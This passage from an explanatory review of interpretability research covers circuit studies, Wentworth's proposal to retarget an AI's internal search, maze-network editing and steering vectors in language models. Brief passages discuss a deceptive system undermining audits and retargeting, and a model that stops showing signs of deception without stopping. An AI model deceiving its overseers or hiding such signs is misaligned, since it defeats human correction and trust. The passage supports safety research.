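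The methods for finding the relevant parts did carry over. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the summed direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

Working out what information the components carried was harder. The most interesting heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. The signals that determined where these heads attended could be compressed to three dimensions without losing performance. The researchers guessed that these signals represented something like "second item in the list". If so, the compressed signals should have worked equally well when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, but they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The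 heads seemed to use both a general notion of list position and something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that a network can use messy features even for an algorithmic task.

### How researchers chose their cases

The circuits for curve detection and modular addition are good evidence that people can understand some mechanisms in trained networks, which was an open question in 2018. But researchers often chose cases where they expected to succeed, so these circuits are weak evidence of how much of a network people can understand.

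| Case | Model | Why the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features (2018) | InceptionV1, about 10,000 neurons | Its neurons seemed unusually meaningful |
| Indirect objects (2022) | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | People can state an algorithm for the task |
| Parentheses (2022) | A small transformer | The team already had an explanation to test |
| Multiple choice (2023) | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Choosing the letter is algorithmic; the team used six topics on which the model did well |
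| Athletes' sports (2023) | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | The team expected many neurons to share the work |

Wang and colleagues openly chose an easy case, which is a sensible way to start. But even a hundred circuits picked for their clarity would not show whether 90 percent or 1 percent of a network is readable. Familiar cases also attract more work. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* again used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, partly because earlier work was available for comparison.

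*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) was an exception, because the team at Google DeepMind deliberately looked for a computation spread over many neurons. They traced in outline how Pythia recalls which of three sports each of about 1,500 athletes plays. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name, five MLP layers turn the name into a representation from which a linear probe can read the sport, and later heads carry the sport to the output. The team reduced the middle stage to a five-layer network that named the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

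The team could not explain how those five layers did it. One hypothesis was that the first few layers turn each name into an almost unique code and the rest look the code up. If the code were arbitrary, a probe applied partway through should do no better than chance. Instead, the probe's accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis. The team gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person.

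Nanda and colleagues did not find the failure very surprising in hindsight. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help work out that George Brett played baseball, so the network has to store each fact separately, and nothing in training pushes it to organize them neatly. They recommended treating the lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use the result. This would be enough for many safety purposes if the computations that matter most, such as planning or deception, are more structured than recalling facts about athletes, but it would not be enough to explain the whole network. The team counted the result as evidence against that goal, and Nanda later wrote that it was one of several that had moved him away from ambitious interpretability.

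## The proposal to retarget an AI's internal search

Retargeting an AI would not require anyone to explain how it stores facts about athletes. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people with good enough interpretability tools could find the part of a system that makes plans and give it a different goal. He called the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on two assumptions:

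1. The trained system contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal as an input and returns a plan for achieving it.
2. The system has an internal concept close to something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends.

The first assumption comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argues that training may produce networks that search. The second is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds learning in the same environment end up with much the same concepts. If both hold, researchers still have to find the concept, find the search, and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

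Wentworth expected the details to be messier. He thought researchers would probably have to build the target from the system's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and he guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

### A route planner with a destination slot

Suppose a delivery robot has a map of four places. The drive from the depot to the bridge takes 4 minutes, from the bridge to the station 3, from the bridge to the harbour 6, and from the depot straight to the harbour 15. The robot's planner keeps a destination in one memory slot and finds the quickest route there. With "station" in the slot, the robot crosses the bridge and arrives in 7 minutes. If someone overwrites the slot with "harbour", the robot takes the 10-minute route over the bridge instead of the 15-minute direct road, and nobody has to change its map or teach it the new route.

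A second robot has only habits. At the depot it drives to the bridge, and at the bridge it turns towards the station. It makes the same 7-minute trip as the first robot, so nobody watching that trip could tell them apart. But it has no slot to overwrite, so an engineer who wanted to send it to the harbour would have to change its habit at the bridge. On a map with a thousand junctions, the engineer might have to change hundreds of habits.

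### From checking to repair

Olah's earlier routes to safety used interpretability mostly to check systems or to help people build better ones. Retargeting would instead repair a faulty system directly. Wentworth complained that researchers kept designing complicated alignment schemes and then adding that good interpretability tools would make the schemes work better. He thought researchers who had such tools wouldn't need the schemes.

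The proposal made interpretability a complete plan for inner alignment, because people would set the system's objective themselves. Outer alignment would remain unsolved, since someone would still have to choose the target. Wentworth did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

He also argued that a failed assumption would hurt the plan less than it might seem. Without shared concepts, he said, many other schemes that depend on interpretability would fail too, and a system without a general-purpose search might not be very dangerous. The second reply is weaker because it assumes that danger depends on search, and his main critic expected the systems that matter to have no such search.

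### Whether training would produce such a search

That critic, Rohin Shah, commented on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the first assumption was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with fairly weak arguments behind it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in proposing them. If the delivery robot proposes only routes that end near the station, telling it to prefer the harbour will not get it there.

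Five days after the proposal, Wentworth published a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He defined a general-purpose search by its input, which can be any goal from a broad range, and its output, a plan that does well by that goal. He thought many critics were picturing a process that lists complete plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks for a gap in their calendar, then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time.

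He gave two reasons to expect training to produce a search with a replaceable goal. The first is that searches divide problems into smaller ones. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, involves finding routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento. A system that can run the same search with any start and end point can reuse it for every leg, so a replaceable goal is useful to the system itself.

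The second is that training favours compact solutions. If a solution depends on fewer of a network's parameters, more settings of the other parameters are compatible with it, so training is more likely to find it. In a toy network whose parameters each take one of two values, a solution that fixes ten fewer parameters has 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many compatible settings. One reusable planner may take fewer parameters than thousands of separate habits, if the training tasks are varied enough.

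Counting settings leaves out how training reaches them. A commenter on Wentworth's later post *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) made this objection to a related theory of learning. Training improves a network in small local steps. It will practically never find a solution whose thousand pieces help only once all of them are in place, but it can find one in which each added piece improves the score. The compactness argument therefore also requires a planner to be useful when only partly built.

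Shah also asked which goal people would overwrite, since a system like this would keep giving its search new subgoals. Wentworth answered that they would replace only the outermost goal and let the system set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

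Shah and Wentworth had the same disagreement about people. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with perfect tools for reading and editing the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the retargeted person would pursue their one target far more single-mindedly than a normal person. He argued that people take on new goals all the time and work out how to meet them, and gave the example of a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates.

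Shah's other objection was that retargeting needs very good tools, while other schemes can use poor ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if a tool can confirm only that certain neurons are active, one system could use it to show that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Such limited evidence would not be enough for retargeting. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on this point and on whether the search exists.

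### Heuristics tied to one goal

Practical searches use heuristics, which are rough guides to where a good answer is likely to be. A well-known route-finding method, A*, explores places in order of a score, lowest first:

score = cost of getting here + estimated cost from here to the goal

Shah argued that retargeting a search like this would require changing the estimates as well as the goal. Suppose the delivery robot has learned only how far each place is from the station, which is 0 minutes for the station and 9 for the harbour. If someone now writes "harbour" in the goal slot, the station scores 7 + 0 = 7 and the harbour scores 10 + 9 = 19, so the planner still checks the station first. On a large map, it might explore every street around the station before trying the harbour.

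Another commenter, Mark Xu, gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, but its heuristics estimate whether a move will help it win. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, neither those heuristics nor its tables of solved endgames would help. Similarly, an AI might have a concept of human values but little skill at predicting how its actions would affect them in the long run. It would have to learn that skill, and meanwhile it might lose out to AIs that nobody had retargeted.

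Wentworth replied that systems can generate heuristics for new goals, for example by ignoring some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. A planner that ignores the walls of a maze can use the straight-line distance to estimate how far it is from the exit, or from any other destination. He also argued that most heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, finding a free hour first is a good way to plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. He accepted that specialised AIs would often be better at their own tasks, but thought most of the risk would come from general ones.

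How much ability a system would keep after retargeting therefore depends on how much of its skill is knowledge of its surroundings rather than knowledge of its old goal. Evan Murphy, another commenter, suggested that finding the search would be valuable even if nobody could redirect it, because developers could see its target and adjust the training. The plan would then be a form of auditing again, though it would give developers more information than a pass or a fail.

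### Hidden goals and unclear concepts

A deceptive system could undermine retargeting as well as auditing. Some readers again proposed using interpretability tools from the start of training, and Wentworth already expected to retarget the search repeatedly as it formed. But early in training, the system may not have learned the concept its developers want to target. They would have to keep the system safe until it learned that concept, perhaps in an isolated test environment.

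Even if researchers find a concept in a network, it may not mean quite what they think. Networks learn concepts only as precisely as training requires. A network's concept of "what the user intends" might match the human one in every familiar case but have no definite meaning in new ones. One critic compared this to an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. The question is meaningful, but "soul" does not pick out exactly what the altruist cares about and can be translated in more than one way.

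Wentworth took up this problem in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), arguing that an approximate concept would be good enough if it was never far wrong. Suppose the system's concept scores every outcome within ε of its true value, and the system picks the outcome with the highest score. That score may be too high by up to ε, and the score of the truly best outcome may be too low by up to ε, so the choice can be at most 2ε worse than the best. This guarantee disappears if the concept is accurate only for familiar outcomes, because a powerful search may find an unfamiliar one that scores far too high. Similarly, in a well-known story, Soviet planners judged a factory by the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

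He thought existing editing methods fell far short of what retargeting needs. His example was ROME, a technique that changes single facts stored in a language model, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Methods like this rely on the assumption that a network's concepts come in units that researchers find convenient, such as neurons or directions. In his view, neurons look polysemantic because people have chosen the wrong units.

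Two years later, retargeting was still part of his central plan, and he still regarded understanding natural abstraction as the main obstacle. His clearest example of a natural concept was the energy of a gas. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost everything else that could help predict the gas's behaviour, so any mind that studies gases has reason to use the concept of energy. A commenter on the 2025 update replied that love and humour are different, because they may depend on how human minds are built. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an undated entry in an online survey of the field, estimated that the whole natural abstractions research programme, including retargeting, had the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers.

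### Several drives instead of one goal

At around the same time, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope were developing a rival account called shard theory. It holds that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which then become active again in similar situations. Over time this produces several drives, or shards, that each influence behaviour only in some contexts. A delivery robot might have one drive to follow main roads, another to avoid crowds and a third to stay near places where it can recharge. It could still make plans, but competing drives would shape them, and no single component would hold its goal. Turner and colleagues later looked for such drives in a maze-solving network.

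The two accounts predict different results from the same experiments:

| Experiment | One search with a replaceable goal | Several context-dependent drives |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite one goal representation | The system pursues the new goal competently everywhere | Behaviour changes only where that drive is active |
| Remove one goal representation | Planning loses its direction | Other drives still guide behaviour |
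| Write in an unfamiliar goal | Existing planning skill carries over | The system has no drive to pursue it |

In 2022, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* called it an open question how much existing networks plan towards internal goals when they have no built-in planner. Researchers have since found planning in networks that play games. These networks are an imperfect test of Wentworth's argument because each learned one game with one aim, so having a replaceable goal would have helped little in training.

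One such game is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to a network's activations to read where it would push each box. The probes showed routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also change what the network did by editing these plans.

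Editing a plan is easier than editing a goal, though. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network. When they edited the direction in which it planned to push a box, its actions changed to match 49 percent of the time on average. When they edited its apparent next target, the closest thing to the delivery robot's destination, this worked only 5 percent of the time. Their probe for the next target was also much less accurate, so they may not have found the right representation. When they stopped pushing the network towards a poor plan, it usually made a better one and followed it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans by their expected value.

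This network's weights suggest why it might be hard to give it a new aim. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes weights that start paths at the boxes and targets, and others that extend the paths one square at a time. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. Moving a target on the board would change the plan, but the aim of bringing boxes to targets seems to be built into the weights that start the paths. The researchers did extend the network's abilities. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

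In at least one chess network, later processing can override the result of planning. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero considers future moves in some positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers found the right move but its final output was different. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Retargeting only the look-ahead in such a network would leave the preference in place, and it could still override the new plan.

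## Editing the goal of a maze-solving network

In early 2023, Alex Turner and a small team looked for competing drives inside a maze-solving network trained by Langosco and colleagues. Turner and Udell posted the first results online that March as *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In October the team published a paper of the same title (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which measured how well its edits to the network worked.

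The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and has to reach a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of four directions and to staying put. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

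Langosco and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 mazes, always placing the cheese in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

### When the mouse chose the cheese

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the mouse's route doesn't reveal which of the two it is seeking. The team therefore studied mazes with a decision square, a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without such a fork and those with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training, which left 5,239 runs.

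The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which turns several measurements into a probability, was right 82.4 percent of the time using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

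The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9 percent without it.

In a regression predicting the network's behavior, the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps was included. A planner that knew the number of steps would not need the straight-line distance, and Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates cheese-seeking, as shard theory would suggest. The evidence is fairly thin. The two distances, measured from the decision square, are closely correlated (0.886), and leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the regression's accuracy only to 81.7 percent. When the team repeated the regression on 13 networks with different training regions, the straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect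 in one.

The March post had used slightly different factors and reported a puzzling effect. The mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. A commenter warned that correlated factors can produce misleading signs, and after further analysis the team agreed that the effect was probably a statistical artefact.

"Cheese or corner" also oversimplifies what the network pursued. In some mazes the mouse settled well short of the corner without going to the cheese. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions because they expected to find two goals.

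Training had not rewarded going to the corner in itself, and a mouse that went to the 5×5 block and stopped would often have missed the cheese. One commenter on the post argued that this counts against the common view that training selects whichever goal earns the most reward, with the network's other tendencies only breaking ties. Another doubted that anyone held that view, since it implies that training would usually produce a network that memorised its mazes.

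### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that works like a coarse map of the maze. Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They looked through the other channels by eye and found ten more that followed the cheese.

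They then tested whether these channels carried only the cheese's location, using the same kind of swap as causal scrubbing. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another. If so, the mouse should act as though the cheese were where it was in the second maze, and the swap should make no difference when the cheese was in the same place in both.

Across 200 mazes, swapping in channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carried the cheese's location, but also something else that affected the mouse's choices.

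A broader measurement, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result:

| Channels swapped | Average change in action probabilities, same cheese location | Average change, random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese channels, as the team had predicted. But swapping those channels still had about 70 percent of its effect when the location stayed the same. Turner found this result a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were right. The team suspected that the channels they had picked had a large influence on behaviour generally. An average over all squares can also hide big changes at a few important forks.

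### Moving the target with one number

If channel 55 gives the rest of the network the cheese's location, changing that location in the channel should redirect the mouse. The team picked a target square and set the single activation at the matching position on the channel's grid to +5.5, compared with the usual value of about 0.6 at the cheese. The mouse often went to the chosen part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

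To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and scored the direct route from the start to that square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the correct first move, p₂ that of the second, and so on for all n moves. If a route takes three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6. Taking the root makes the scores of long and short routes comparable.

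On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. These scores are not success rates, since a mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.7 at every step has less than a 0.1 percent chance of completing a 20-step route without a mistake. It can still recover from a wrong turn. Squares near the mouse's usual route to the corner scored well even without an edit.

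The edit was much less effective for targets off that route. When the team edited the seven most effective channels, the average score was about 0.9 for targets on the route to the corner, but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from the route and about 0.2 at 50 steps. Even at those distances, the edit made the mouse more likely to reach the target than before. A member of the team guessed that in the largest mazes, the edits would succeed about 50 percent of the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent for the bottom-right.

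Moving the real cheese to a square drew the mouse there more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network also followed the cheese in ways they had not found.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

The team had tried a cruder edit first, before anyone looked at individual channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse at its starting square both times, and took the difference between the activations:

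cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then changed the activations at every later step in that maze:

new activations = normal activations + α × cheese vector

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. Suppose the layer had only two activations, (4, 1) with the cheese and (1, 3) without it. The cheese vector would be (3, −2). If the activations were (5, 2) when the mouse reached a fork, subtracting the vector would change them to (2, 4). At the starting square, the subtraction must give exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Nothing guarantees this once the mouse has moved, so the result at the fork was not certain in advance.

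In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually went towards the top right instead. Random vectors of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, which surprised the team, who had thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese.

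Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the network from detecting cheese at one particular place. Adding the vector would then have little effect, because the network already detected the cheese. His hypothesis also predicted that a vector from one maze would work in another with cheese in the same place, and it did. The vector generally stopped working when the cheese was more than about two squares from its original position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as if the team had removed the cheese, though in a few it did not.

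A colleague then challenged Turner to find a second vector. If the method was as general as he hoped, the colleague argued, it should work for more than cheese. Turner used an observation of Grietzer's, that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to the extreme corner. He edited a maze to add such a path and again took the difference:

top-right vector = activations with the added path − activations in the original maze

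The paper's main text reverses this subtraction, but one of its captions gives it in this order. Turner had given his first attempt a 30 percent chance of working, and it worked. Adding the vector drew the mouse to the corner even in mazes where it had stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in others, though a vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Multiplying the vector by five or ten often had little further effect, but multiplying it by 20 ruined the mouse's navigation.

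When Turner combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. He also tried the cheese vector on Langosco and colleagues' other maze networks. It worked on all those that ever steered the mouse on a detour for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for one that rarely did.

| Edit | Main result | Where it failed |
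|---|---|---|
| Swap the eleven channels with those from another maze | Changed the likeliest move at the fork in 40% of cases | If the new cheese location was at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right |
| Set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 | Average score of 0.647 | Targets far from the route to the corner |
| Set one activation in all eleven channels to +1.0 | Average score of 0.695 | The same targets; real cheese worked better |
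| Subtract the cheese vector | Median probability of turning to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 | Mazes with cheese in a different place; adding the vector did almost nothing |
| Add the top-right vector | Mouse more likely to reach the corner | Many small mazes; subtracting the vector did almost nothing |

### A goal or a belief about the cheese

The team described the channels as part of the network's motivation. One commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked why channel 55 wasn't just the network's belief about where the cheese was. Moving the cheese should change a belief about its location but not the desire for cheese.

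The team replied that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that do not look like motivation on their own. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, and channel 55 is an input to that part. They also replied that different cheese channels seemed to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 had a more local effect than editing channel 55.

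The commenter accepted that motivation is made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs could control a more capable agent. The commenter argued that if an agent makes complicated plans, nobody can reliably work out which false belief would make it put the red balls in the blue basket. The team member who had given the first reply agreed, did not think retargeting an AGI's search was practical, and was more interested in how training produces motivations.

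The results fit the belief interpretation better. Someone could send the delivery robot to the harbour by overwriting its destination slot, or by changing its map so that the station appears to be where the harbour is. The robot makes the same trip either way, but in the second case its destination is still the station. Editing channel 55 looks more like changing the map. After the edit, the mouse sometimes ignored the new location if it was far from the corner, just as it ignores distant cheese, so the edit doesn't seem to have changed how the network weighed cheese against the corner.

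The top-right vector is a better candidate for a goal. Mini and colleagues hypothesised that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But the vector comes from mazes with an added path to the corner, so it might make the network act as though such a path existed. This would also explain why subtracting the vector did nothing in mazes without the path, since there was nothing to remove. Turner wrote that he did not know why subtraction failed.

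### An agent with several targets

Later researchers extended the work to Heist, a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks that guard a gem. They trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers, then put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks. The agent could reach any of them directly, but it went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

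In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, so no object had its own channels. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers to look for separate representations, but found the same pattern.

The researchers could still redirect the agent by adding one number to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made it go to the green key 94 percent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key, but only 52 percent of the time, and no number they tried in that layer made it go to the gem more than about 3 percent of the time. They could not predict which number would lead to which object, and the kind of vectors that had worked in the cheese mazes worked much less well here.

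They proposed that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. Raising all the activations therefore makes the game look further along than it is, and the agent moves on to the next key. They checked this by setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero, and the agent always went to the remaining arm. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the arms they had set to zero, whatever was in them.

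On this account, the researchers had again changed how the network represented its situation, this time by changing which places it represented as already dealt with. Heist comes from the same collection of games as the cheese mazes, and both networks learned to navigate mazes from pictures. But the second network represented its targets differently, so researchers had to find a new way to edit them. Most of the results came from a single saved version of the network, and many of the edits used values outside its normal range.

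### What follows for retargeting and for language models

After an edit, the mouse could often find its way around walls to a new place, so the maze network had some of the reusable skill that Wentworth's proposal needs. But the cheese's position within the 5×5 block varied between training mazes, so the network already needed to take a location as input. The team never tried to make the network pursue a different kind of goal, such as visiting every dead end.

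The failures look more like what shard theory predicts. Changing the apparent location of the cheese worked mainly where cheese-seeking was already strong. When the team suppressed cheese-seeking, the mouse went to the corner instead of wandering aimlessly. But the mouse had learned to travel from the bottom left to the top right, so it may just have been less skilled at going elsewhere, and its preference for the corner could be a habit that needs no planning.

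Targets were also unusually easy to edit in the maze. A position in channel 55 corresponds to a place in the maze, so anyone choosing a new target knows which number to change. Language models have no such map for honesty or loyalty. Researchers can also easily make two pictures that differ only in whether they contain cheese, but it is much harder to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model is being deceptive. And an observer can see whether the mouse has reached a square, but may not be able to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving people or only stopped showing signs of it.

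Turner nevertheless hoped that the method would carry over. In the March post, the team proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which holds that people can deeply change many of a model's safety-relevant properties by adding or subtracting simple vectors, without retraining it. They imagined recording a model's activations on prompts that encourage nice and not-nice answers, then adding the difference to make it nicer. Turner had initially given a 60 percent chance that such edits could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered it to 35 percent after other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 65 percent after further results. He said that whether the edits would work deeply or reliably was a separate question.

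Turner also had reason to think the maze network was a difficult test. Unlike a transformer, it has no residual stream running through all its layers, so adding a vector halfway through seemed more likely to disrupt the later computation. He could not explain why the vectors worked, or why their effects seemed to add together. By the end of March his team had begun trying the method on GPT-2.

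## Steering language models by adding vectors

Turner's team had made the cheese vector by comparing two mazes. For language models they compared two prompts, and Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called the method activation addition. Other researchers had already steered language models with vectors, but they had to run a separate search to find each one. Activation addition needs only a pair of short prompts and no training:

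1. Choose two prompts that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until they have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, and add the vector, multiplied by a coefficient c, to the activations for the first few tokens.
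5. Let the model finish its computation and write a continuation.

The arithmetic is the same as for the cheese vector. The team mainly tested the method on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued "you're a coward". When the team added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5, it continued "you're a wonderful person".

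Adding an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector with a coefficient of 10 made the model's text angrier but still readable, even though the vector was nearly ten times the size of the activations it was added to. A random vector matched in size to the anger vector at a coefficient of 1 hardly changed the output, so the vector's direction matters.

### What activation addition changed

The team's most thorough tests used a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90 percent of the steered continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 percent normally. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, and compared the vector with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. In this table, a value below 1 means that the model predicted the text better than it normally does:

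| Sentences | With the vector | With the word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector and inserting an extra word both made the model better at predicting text about weddings. Only the extra word made it worse at predicting other text, so the two methods must affect the model differently.

Changing the tone of a text was harder. In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues asked models to continue negative film reviews in a positive way. Meta's LLaMA-3 did so 42 percent of the time without steering and 67 percent with it. Steering also made the text less fluent, and its perplexity, as measured by another model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2. On a test of toxic language, steering lowered LLaMA-3's score only from 0.114 to 0.108.

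The method was also sensitive to wording. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did little, and "Anger" minus "Calm" worked but the same pair in lower case did not. The team spent about an hour trying to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French and failed, though a reader later found one. For each printed example, they generated three continuations and showed the most striking one.

Even so, one reader wrote in May 2023 that the work was the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, and that it had lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1 percent. Turner and colleagues speculated that the vectors change a model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities", but they measured topics, sentiment and toxicity.

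### A vector for truthfulness

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) targeted truthfulness, a property closer to alignment. The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, to tell true answers from false ones. The probes' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model produced true answers. The researchers took this as a sign that the activations contained information that the model's answers did not reflect.

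They fitted a probe to the output of every attention head and kept the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. For each of these heads, they averaged the activations for true answers and for false answers, and took the direction from the second average to the first. They then shifted the head's output along that direction for every token the model wrote:

new output = normal output + α × σ × direction

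Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along the direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. They settled on α = 15.

A model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" every time. The benchmark's main score therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| LLaMA-7B | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
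|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Steered | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Both | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering helped, but showing the model some good answers first helped more. The two together were slightly better than either alone.

The effect was larger on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained for conversation. Its truthful answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 percent, and its combined score from 51.5 to 74.0 percent. Dividing the combined score by the truthful rate shows that informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent. Vicuna also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its loss rising from 2.63 to 3.36 and its perplexity roughly doubling.

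Li and colleagues also steered LLaMA-7B along the directions that the probes had learned. This raised the combined score from 30.5 to only 34.8 percent, while steering along the difference between averages raised it to 42.3 percent. The best direction for reading truthfulness from the activations was therefore not the best one for changing the answers. Vectors from TruthfulQA also raised accuracy on three other sets of factual questions, by between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points. But "truth" in these tests mostly meant avoiding popular errors, and a model that avoids them may still lie when it has a reason to. Li and colleagues said that their method was nowhere near enough to ensure truthful answers.

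### Vectors for dispositions

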